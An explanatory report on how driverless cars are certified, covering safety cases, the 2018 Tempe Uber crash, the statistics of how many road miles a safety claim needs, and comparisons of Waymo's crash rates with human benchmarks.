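# Certifying automated vehicles: combining road miles, safety cases and evidence about fused sensor perception

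## What has to be shown before a driverless car is approved

In a driverless car, sensors and software do all of the driving and no person stands by to take over. In many countries, a public authority has to approve such a car before anyone can buy it or ride in it. In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out what a manufacturer must submit and what the authority must check. Certification is difficult mainly because the authority needs good reason to believe that the car will very rarely hurt anyone before the car has driven very far.

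An automated driving system, or ADS, drives a driverless car. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering society SAE International, defines an ADS as hardware and software that can together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. That task includes steering, braking, watching the road and planning maneuvers, but not choosing the destination. SAE ranks automation from Level 0 to Level 5 and uses the term ADS from Level 3 up. A Level 3 car still needs a person who takes over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, the system itself must bring the car to a stable stop when it cannot go on, so a driverless car does not need a human driver ready to take over.

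Almost every ADS is designed for a limited set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system with a narrow ODD. The system drives only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. A robotaxi's ODD may cover a whole city, day and night.

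### One braking decision

An automated driving system (ADS) gets from sensor readings to braking in several steps. A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 helps show these steps because investigators reconstructed it second by second. An Uber test SUV, with the ADS driving and a human operator in the driver's seat, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street where there was no crosswalk.

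Sensing comes first. Cameras record images, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar measures distance and speed with radio waves. Fortune (2018), citing investigators' preliminary findings, reported that the SUV's radar and lidar detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact. The SUV hit her at 39 mph. A car at that speed travels roughly 100 meters in six seconds, which is ample room to stop.

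Perception turns the readings into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a speed. Sensor fusion merges the data from several sensors into one such list, and the Uber SUV fused data from all three kinds of sensor. Its software labeled Herzberg first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle.

The ADS then predicts where each object will be a few seconds later. This prediction depends on the object's label, since vehicles and pedestrians move differently. A later investigators' report, quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), found that the system could not correctly predict her path because the label kept changing.

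Planning uses those predictions to choose a path and a speed. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the system identified a bicycle moving into the SUV's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash. About 20 meters remained, which was too little to brake safely and avoid the pedestrian.

Normally the car then sends the planned deceleration to the brakes. In Tempe, the car's automatic emergency braking was switched off, so the last safeguard was the operator, who was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment as a contributing factor.

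Most of this chain now uses machine learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned "sensor fusion encoder" that merges camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects so that the car can react quickly. A vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, runs alongside it and interprets complicated scenes from camera data. Tsui's slides, *ML at Waymo* (2026), show another learned component that uses the output of both to make predictions about other road users and produce driving actions. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla and Wayve describe much the same design.

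Approval authorities face a difficulty because nobody can read the code and find the rule that classifies a shape as a pedestrian. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining assurance in safety-critical software, so evidence from actual operation matters more.

### How often, where, and compared with whom

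A claim that a car is safe enough needs a number, usually the failure rate per mile, which is the probability that a driven mile contains the event of interest, such as a fatal crash. The simplest model, which Zhao and colleagues use as an approximation, assumes that every mile carries the same probability and no mile affects another. They use 10<sup>-10</sup> fatal events per mile, or one in ten billion miles, as an example of the rate an ADS might reach if it met its likely safety target.

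A failure rate means little without the operational profile, which is how often each operating condition occurs in the driving the claim covers. For example, if a car has one crash per million miles on dry roads and ten per million in rain, it will have about 1.2 crashes per million miles in a city where 2 percent of its miles are driven in rain, and 2.8 in a city where 20 percent are. The rate more than doubles even though the car and its ODD are the same.

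The number also has to be compared with something, usually the crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads. Regulators and companies do not all use the same human drivers as the benchmark. Tsui's slides compare Waymo's cars with an average human driver over the same distance in the same cities. The European Commission's regulation treats a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. New UN rules require driverless vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The choice of benchmark could matter a good deal, because the average includes the crashes of drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car can beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

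Whatever safety measure is used, somebody has to turn it into an acceptance criterion, the threshold that evidence must meet before the authority accepts the claim. An example is a maximum accident rate per kilometer, taken from traffic statistics.

### Broken parts and wrong judgments

The radar and lidar in Tempe detected Herzberg in time, but the system misinterpreted their data. Car engineers treat that kind of error separately from a broken part.

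ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a radar that loses power or a bug that crashes a program. A newer standard, ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), covers hazards that arise without such faults. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that brakes on the highway because it mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead, even though every component works as designed. ISO says such hazards are a particular concern for functions that use machine learning.

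ISO 21448 traces such hazards to two sources, both present in the Tempe crash. The first is an incomplete specification. The investigators' report found that Uber's design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." The second is inadequate performance, as when the software did not classify Herzberg consistently. European law makes the same distinction between faults and misjudgments, using "functional safety" for malfunctions and "operational safety" for cases where a fault-free system misses an object or is hindered by fog or low sun.

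Sensor failures and perception errors call for different evidence. Engineers can build a check that detects a failed radar and makes the car slow down or pull over. A perception system that misreads a scene may produce no fault signal, in which case the car keeps driving.

Werling and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 works by resolving every identified error, and they argue that this cannot work for perception. Take a requirement that the ADS detect any pedestrian within 50 meters and locate them to within one meter. No current perception system meets it every time, and enough testing will always turn up violations. The assessment therefore has to be probabilistic, covering how often the system fails and with what consequences. ISO 21448 suggests breaking an acceptable risk for the whole car down into performance targets for its components, but Werling and colleagues criticize it for being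 vague about how to do so.

### Miles and arguments

The most direct evidence about those probabilities comes from driving on the road. A company records its cars' crash rate per mile and compares it with a human benchmark. By the end of 2025, Waymo's fleet had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver, either carrying passengers or empty, according to Tsui. Road miles are especially valuable because they include mistakes nobody thought to test for.

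Road miles, however, provide little evidence about fatal crashes, the most serious outcome. Over 170 million miles, a car with a fatal-crash rate of 10<sup>-10</sup> per mile would have an expected 0.017 fatal crashes, and a car ten times as dangerous would have 0.17. Both cars would most likely have no fatal crashes, so the record would barely distinguish them. Werling and colleagues call it an "approval trap" to build the car first and then try to prove it safe with road miles alone, because the proof would take a substantial fleet and many years. As Zhao and colleagues note, developers also keep updating their cars and moving them to new places while the miles accumulate, so part of the record may come from software no longer in use or from streets unlike those where the cars will drive next.

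The other kind of evidence is a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. It has claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. The claim might be that the car stops for pedestrians anywhere in its ODD, and the evidence might be track tests, simulations and component measurements. The argument is the reasoning that extends those results to streets where nobody has tested the car. Developers can make a safety case before the car drives its first public mile. They can also draw on knowledge of the design, for example that a simple backup system, which engineers can check by conventional methods, will bring the car to a safe stop.

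A safety case can seem sound but rest on a false assumption. A safety case for the Uber SUV, for example, might have claimed that the car yields to pedestrians, citing thousands of successful tests at crosswalks. Even if every test result were true, the conclusion would have been false on that street in Tempe, because the argument assumed that people cross where they are supposed to.

### Before approval and after

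Before approval, the version of the car that the public will ride in has driven relatively little, so approval has to depend mainly on the safety case. After approval, the cars accumulate miles quickly, and regulators increasingly require manufacturers to collect and report data from them, which European law calls in-service monitoring and reporting.

The rules adopted by a UN vehicle standards forum in June 2026 follow that division. Before deployment, manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. Afterwards, they must continuously monitor the car's performance and report on it. According to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

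The UN Regulation on approval is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member states of it on July 30, 2026, and they have six months to object. The Regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Monitoring can reveal that an assumption accepted at approval was false, but only after the car is sharing the road with the public. That is a reason to examine the assumptions closely before approval, starting with those about perception.

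### Why fused perception matters

Much of the confidence in a safety case comes from assuming that when one sensor misses something, another will detect it. Werling and colleagues give a simplified example in which a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. If their misses are statistically independent, the combined system fails in only about 11 of every million encounters. Engineers who tested only whether the whole car stopped would need about 100,000 successful stops to show the same, so assuming independence reduces the testing a hundredfold. But if a common cause, such as fog or a calibration error, makes two of the three sensors miss the pedestrian in one encounter out of 10,000, the car fails about ten times as often as calculated. A test of 1,000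 encounters has a 90 percent chance of never including that condition. Sensors can also detect an object without the software being able to identify it. The SUV in Tempe had all three kinds of sensor, but its software could not tell whether Herzberg was a pedestrian, a vehicle or a bicycle.

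## How many miles a statistical claim needs

Suppose a company wants to show, from road miles alone, that its car is at least as safe as human drivers. The simplest test is to drive a long way without a fatal crash. If each mile carries a probability p of a fatal crash, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Once n is large enough that this chance falls to 5 percent, a car with a rate of p or higher would very probably have had a fatal crash. A record without one therefore supports the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is below p.

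Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). When p is very small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the company needs about 3/p clean miles, and ten times as many to support a claim of a rate ten times lower.

Zhao and colleagues explain that "95 percent confidence" means that if the rate were above p, the chance of a clean record would be at most 5 percent. It is easily misread as a 95 percent chance that the car is safe. That probability also depends on what the engineers knew before the test, and finding it requires a Bayesian calculation.

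### The RAND example

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this formula to American roads, where 32,719 people died in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. With p = 1.09 × 10<sup>-8</sup>, automated cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that their fatality rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

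Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper. The project later became Waymo, which counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The required distance is therefore now within reach for the largest fleet, but the test also requires that nobody die over those miles and that the car stay the same throughout.

The number of miles required depends on the human death rate used as the benchmark. The latest official rate is an early estimate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, from *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road safety agency. This rate raises the requirement to 294 million miles. A full year is a fairer benchmark, because the rate is usually higher in the second half. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities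 and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which gives 272 million miles. All these rates count deaths, and some crashes kill several people, so a company that counted fatal crashes instead would have a lower benchmark and need more miles.

The confidence level affects the required mileage more than these small shifts in the benchmark do. At RAND's rate, 99 percent confidence takes about 420 million miles and 50 percent takes only 64 million. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent confidence for vehicle components.

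A clean-record test would also often fail good cars. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The chance rises to 9 percent for a car that is 20 percent safer and 22 percent for one that is twice as safe. Even a car ten times as safe would fail about one time in four. A company with a good car should therefore expect some deaths, and it needs a test that allows for them.

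### When deaths occur

The number of deaths over many miles follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. The distribution depends only on the expected number of deaths, which is the death rate multiplied by the miles driven. For any observed count, we can calculate the expected number at which there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing that many deaths or fewer. Dividing this upper limit by the benchmark death rate gives the miles needed to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the vehicles' death rate is no higher than the benchmark.

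| Deaths observed | Upper limit on expected deaths (95%) | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 1.02 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million | 294 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million | 465 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million | 617 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million | 760 million |

At RAND's rate, the first death adds 160 million miles to the required test, and each later death adds somewhat less. But the company has to fix the mileage in advance. If it extends the test after every death until the car passes, an unsafe car gets several chances to pass and the real error rate rises above 5 percent.

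The table also shows that a car can pass on so few events only if its observed death rate is far below that of human drivers. Three deaths in 711 million miles is 0.42 per 100 million miles, less than 40 percent of the human rate. A car with a smaller advantage needs a far longer test.

### Why a 20 percent improvement takes billions of miles

Kalra and Paddock consider a car whose true death rate is 0.872 per 100 million miles, 20 percent below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths on average and the car about 43. Counts like these vary by chance, typically by about their square root, which is 6.6 for a count of 43. A one-sided test at 95 percent confidence requires a gap of 1.645 times that, or about 11 deaths. The gap between 54 and 43 is just big enough, which is how RAND arrives at 5 billion miles (4.97 billion before rounding).

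Even then, the car would pass only about half the time, because bad luck would push its count above 43 in the other tests. To give the car an 80 percent chance of passing, the company would have to drive 11.3 billion miles, which would take the hundred-car fleet 518 years. RAND's figures of 5 billion and 11 billion miles are therefore for the same car with the same 20 percent improvement, and differ only in the chance that the car passes.

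Smaller improvements take many more miles to show. The expected gap in deaths grows in proportion to the miles, but chance variation grows only with their square root, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles needed. For a car 5 percent better than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock get 215 billion miles at the same 80 percent chance. Their separate figure of 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected, is for measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20 percent either way.

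They call their figures optimistic because the calculation treats the human death rate as exactly known and constant. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, and that rate changes. According to NHTSA, it fell from 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles in 2021 to 1.10 in 2025. A car with a steady rate of 1.10 would have had a death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers in 2021 and equal to theirs in 2025.

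A regulator could instead use a less demanding test that Kalra and Paddock mention, called a non-inferiority test. It requires showing only that the car is at most slightly worse than human drivers. If the allowed margin is 10 percent and the car is actually 20 percent better, their formula gives about 5 billion miles instead of 11 billion. The hundred cars would still need about 230 years to drive that far.

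### Testing crashes instead of deaths

Less serious crashes are much more common, so a company can test their rate sooner. For every 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock count 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes among human drivers. Showing with 95 percent confidence that automated cars match those rates takes 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash. Showing a 20 percent improvement, with an 80 percent chance of passing, takes 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes. One hundred cars could drive the 65 million miles in about three years.

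In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a mailing-list reply to news of the RAND study, Bishop (2016) suggested that crashes might be a better metric than fatalities. Bishop argued that seat belts and airbags keep many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them.

I think the suggestion is right about testing and leaves a gap when it comes to deaths.

 

The death rate per mile is the crash rate multiplied by the number of deaths per crash. In RAND's figures, human drivers have about one death for every 174 reported crashes. If driverless cars have half as many crashes per mile but twice as many deaths per crash, their death rate is the same as human drivers'. Anyone who infers a death rate from a crash rate has to assume that driverless cars' crashes are no deadlier than human drivers' crashes.

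That assumption could easily fail. Seat belts and airbags protect the people inside the car, but not pedestrians such as Elaine Herzberg, who was killed in Tempe. An ADS might also avoid nearly all low-speed bumps in traffic and still, very rarely, hit a pedestrian at full speed because its software misjudged the scene. It would then have a very low crash rate, but an unusually large share of its crashes would be fatal.

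Testing the assumption with road miles takes at least as many miles as testing the death rate itself. Showing that no more than one crash in 174 is fatal requires about 520 crashes without a death, which would take 275 million miles at the human crash rate. Support for the assumption has to come from other evidence, such as data on impact speeds and on who was hit.

Crashes must also be counted in the same way for human drivers and driverless fleets. People do not report every crash, and Kalra and Paddock estimate that the true rate for human drivers may be 382 per 100 million miles, twice the reported rate. A driverless fleet that logged all its crashes and had 300 per 100 million miles would look worse than human drivers if compared with their reported rate, but better if compared with the estimated one.

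### What the calculation assumes

All of these mileages depend on a constant rate, independent miles and representative driving, and each of these assumptions can fail.

A constant accident rate requires a car that does not change, but developers update their cars throughout testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rate might still stay roughly constant as the learned software changes if a simple backup system that does not use machine learning prevents most accidents. They call this only a first approximation, because new software makes different mistakes and the backup may handle those less well.

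Fatal crashes are probably not independent, because every car in a fleet runs the same software. Suppose they came in groups of ten because a storm triggered the same defect in cars across a city. At the same average death rate, these groups would be a tenth as frequent as single crashes, so a company would be much more likely to get a clean record by luck. It would need 2.75 billion miles without a fatal crash, instead of 275 million, for the same confidence.

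Representative driving means test miles that match the operational profile of the car's later public use, and the benchmark has to match that profile too. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so a company would need about 640 million miles without a death to show that its cars match drivers in Rhode Island, and about 190 million in New Mexico. RAND used the national average because it was assessing cars that could drive anywhere, but a robotaxi confined to one city needs a local benchmark.

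### An older result about testing

Software engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined requirements such as the civil aircraft limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years.

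If a system fails at a constant but unknown rate, and the observer starts with no opinion about that rate, then after t<sub>0</sub> hours without a failure, the chance of running for another t hours without one is t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has a one-half chance of running for another 1,000 without one. To have the same chance of completing a billion hours without a failure, it must first run for a billion hours without one, which would take a single machine more than 100,000 years.

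In *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini points out that RAND's finding was "not news" for this reason. The paper's example is a car that has driven a million miles without a death, when the goal is less than one death per 100 million miles. By the 1993 formula, the car has a 1 in 101 chance of driving the next 100 million miles without a death.

An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can claim more, but the claim then rests almost entirely on that prior belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but they can test it for only a thousand. They essentially have to believe that it meets this requirement before they start testing. A good track record is a weak basis for such a belief. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing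 else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes in a row, the next attempt still has a 1-in-12 chance of failure.

The limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the claim, the confidence required and how much testing is feasible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected some later writers' reading of the 1993 paper as setting a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt is then whether the simulator and the software that decides what counts as a failure are correct.

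For cars, the number of miles needed depends heavily on the target. At 25 mph, the human death rate in RAND's example is about 2.7 per 10 million hours, roughly 270 times the rate the aircraft requirement allows. A large fleet can collect enough miles to test whether automated vehicles meet that target. A target of 10<sup>-10</sup> fatal events per mile is close to the aircraft requirement, and demonstrating it takes 30 billion miles without a fatal event.

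### Why fewer takeovers do not prove safety

Developers fix faults as they find them in road testing, and reliability growth models use the resulting trend as evidence by extrapolating from the times between successive failures. Littlewood and Strigini applied one such model to a command and control system and found diminishing returns. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first, so the remaining ones are rare. They take longer to find, and fixing each one helps less.

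Deaths and serious crashes are too rare to show a trend, but disengagements, in which a test driver takes over from the ADS, happen often enough. Either the system prompts a takeover or the driver decides to take over. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted several growth models to 51 months of Waymo's public disengagement data. After correcting the models for their past errors, they found the forecasts useful for planning tests, but they warned against treating a fall in disengagements as an improvement in safety.

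The number of disengagements depends on the test driver as well as the car. Drivers take over when nothing is wrong, because the ride is uncomfortable or they do not trust the car in unfamiliar traffic. They also miss dangers that happen to end harmlessly. As the car improves, Zhao and colleagues argue, drivers are likely to trust it more and watch it less closely, so they may fail to step in when they should. Disengagements would then fall partly because supervision had become worse. A company that the public judges by this number also has a reason to reduce takeovers without making the car safer.

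Even if every takeover marked a real hazard, a falling average would not show that every update was an improvement, and the public will ride in the version with the latest update. If that update made the car much more dangerous, the model's forecast would stay favorable until the next failures arrived. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about repairs in 1993. They argued that most growth models assume every fix works or average out the setbacks, but that a bad fix can do unlimited harm. The only way they saw to rule out such harm was a long run without failures after the fix.

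Disengagement logs are still useful for finding near misses and correcting their causes. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that growth models could help set the prior belief for a Bayesian calculation. The developer would first have to remove needless takeovers from the logs and add the dangers that drivers missed. The model would also need a record of being right about 99 percent of the time when it claimed 99 percent confidence, and researchers have rarely checked growth models at that confidence level.

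## What the crash records of driverless fleets show

Unlike disengagement logs, crash records don't depend on the test driver's judgment. Most of the usable evidence from them concerns Waymo, because other American operators publish little or none of the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. Waymo's latest figures, released in September, run through June 2026. CarScoops covered them that month in *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

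Waymo reports that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its rates and percentages work out to about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers. For crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, the figures are about 80 for Waymo and 437 for human drivers. For crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, they are about 3 and 58. These figures include injuries to anyone, such as pedestrians and people in other cars, and crashes that someone else caused.

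These counts could vary by chance. If we treat the human benchmark as exact, the 95 percent Poisson interval for the reduction is 79 to 85 percent for injury crashes and 85 to 99 percent for serious ones.

| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
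| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Waymo's crash rate varies fairly little from city to city, while the human benchmark more than triples between Phoenix and San Francisco. The reduction in each city therefore depends heavily on how Waymo calculates the benchmark. Some cities also have too few miles for a reliable comparison of serious crashes. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta and lists this as a 100 percent reduction, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15 percent chance of having none.

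### How to build a human benchmark

Researchers compare crash rates because a growing fleet can have more crashes even as it gets safer. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reported that Waymo's Los Angeles crashes tripled as the fleet expanded, while crashes per mile fell. For human drivers, researchers have to calculate the rate from police records and estimates of how far people drive.

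Waymo's method begins by matching human crashes and mileage to its own by place, type of road and type of vehicle (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*). The comparison therefore covers passenger vehicles on surface streets and excludes freeways.

The next step is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a company counts every crash that one of its cars is in. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 3.2 trillion miles of driving, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet with the crash rate would make it look nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers when it was exactly as safe.

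Comparing driverless cars with human drivers also requires the same definition of a crash for both. Until June 2025, US regulators required operators to report even trivial contact, while drivers in most states need not call the police over a scratch. In 41 percent of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore compares outcomes that appear in both operator reports and police records, such as injuries and airbag deployments. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police data do not count such vehicles.

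Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that, by NHTSA's estimate, go unreported to police. Dividing the rate by 0.68 increases it by almost half. Without this correction, the overall human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to that benchmark would shrink from 82 to 74 percent. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit every city. It does not adjust the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably favors the human drivers in those comparisons.

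Finally, Waymo adjusts for where in a city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, so their average is three. A robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of five. The adjustment cannot yet account for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

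### The insurance institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, addressed the reporting problem by removing driverless-car crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, instead of adding unreported human crashes (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

The researchers started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these because the incident happened on private property, the automation was off, or there was no real crash, as when a parking gate came down on a car. They then read the written accounts of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 159 met that test, even with every "maybe" counted.

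Waymo cars without a human driver accounted for 64 of these crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways, was 4.06. Waymo's rate is 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval from 60 to 75 percent.

Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. Local reporting may explain part of the difference. More than half of San Francisco's police-reported human crashes involved an injury, compared with under a third in Phoenix, which suggests that San Francisco's records omit more minor crashes.

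In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3 percent higher than that of human drivers, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, the rate would have been about half the human rate. The Poisson confidence limits run from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with the much better injury record shown in the table.

### Why the two estimates differ

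Most of the gap between Waymo's 82 percent and the IIHS's 68 percent comes from counting different crashes. Waymo's figure covers only crashes with injuries, while the IIHS figure also includes crashes that caused only minor damage. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found an 81 percent reduction.

The underlying rates are much further apart. Waymo puts its injury-crash rate at 0.67 per million miles and the human rate at 3.77, while the IIHS figures are 0.28 and 1.49. Waymo counts any alleged injury and scales up the human rate to match. The IIHS researchers usually left out cases in which, for example, a person complained of pain and then walked away, and they did not adjust the human rate. Both of Waymo's figures are about two and a half times the IIHS figures, so the ratio of Waymo's crash rate to the human rate is nearly the same in both analyses.

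The Waymo and IIHS estimates differ city by city. Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is more than five times the IIHS one, 6.71 against 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is presumably due to geography, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo weights its benchmark toward the streets its cars use most. The IIHS rates imply injury reductions of 76 percent in San Francisco, 77 percent in Los Angeles and 81 percent in Phoenix, while Waymo's figures are 90, 65 and 71 percent. Chance may account for some of this difference, because each IIHS city figure is based on between two and seven injury crashes. I trust the overall reduction much more than the ranking of cities.

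### Who hits whom

Waymo's advantage is largest at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had 404. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, and human drivers would have had 93. The advantage is much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Its cars had 88 of these, and human drivers would have had 169.

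In the two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS study, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind 13 times, while a Waymo hit the vehicle ahead twice. A robotaxi could cause such rear-end crashes by braking unexpectedly, but Waymos were rear-ended at a rate 40 percent below that of human-driven vehicles, though the uncertainty interval just includes no difference.

Teoh and colleagues judged Waymo's car to be the main contributor in 5 of its 64 driverless crashes, and possibly in 5 more. Police in Arizona reached similar conclusions, blaming the Waymo in 13 percent of 71 crashes, according to a local news investigation relayed by Boing Boing (2025). *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in *Understanding AI*, reviewed the reports on 78 later crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. For comparison, if one driver is to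 blame for each two-car crash, the average driver is to blame for half of the two-car crashes they are in.

Insurance claims also take fault into account, and they do not depend on anyone calling the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare third-party liability claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 percent fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims. In a larger study covering 25 million miles, it had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims. Newer cars with better safety equipment could explain part of the difference, so the larger study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent.

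### What the record says about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2025 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would only just support the claim that Waymo matches them.

At least two fatal crashes fall within those miles. In January 2025, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light. It struck six, including an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another vehicle died, according to Shaban of NBC Bay Area. In September 2025, a motorcycle ran into the back of a Waymo in Tempe. Waymo said its car was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Another car then hit the motorcycle, and the rider died. Understanding AI's *Very few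 of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* quotes Brad Templeton, a former Waymo adviser, as writing that Waymo was "apparently not at fault."

These two crashes cannot be compared directly with the three expected deaths, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles are in the crash. In San Francisco, one person died in a crash involving at least seven vehicles. Since we count every fatal crash involving a Waymo, the human benchmark has to count every vehicle in a fatal crash.

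In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, a fleet would have about six in 271 million miles, and Waymo had two. With two events, the 95 percent upper limit on the expected number is 6.3, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, which is slightly above the human rate. The evidence is therefore encouraging but falls just short of 95 percent confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have two or fewer such crashes over that distance about 6 percent of the time.

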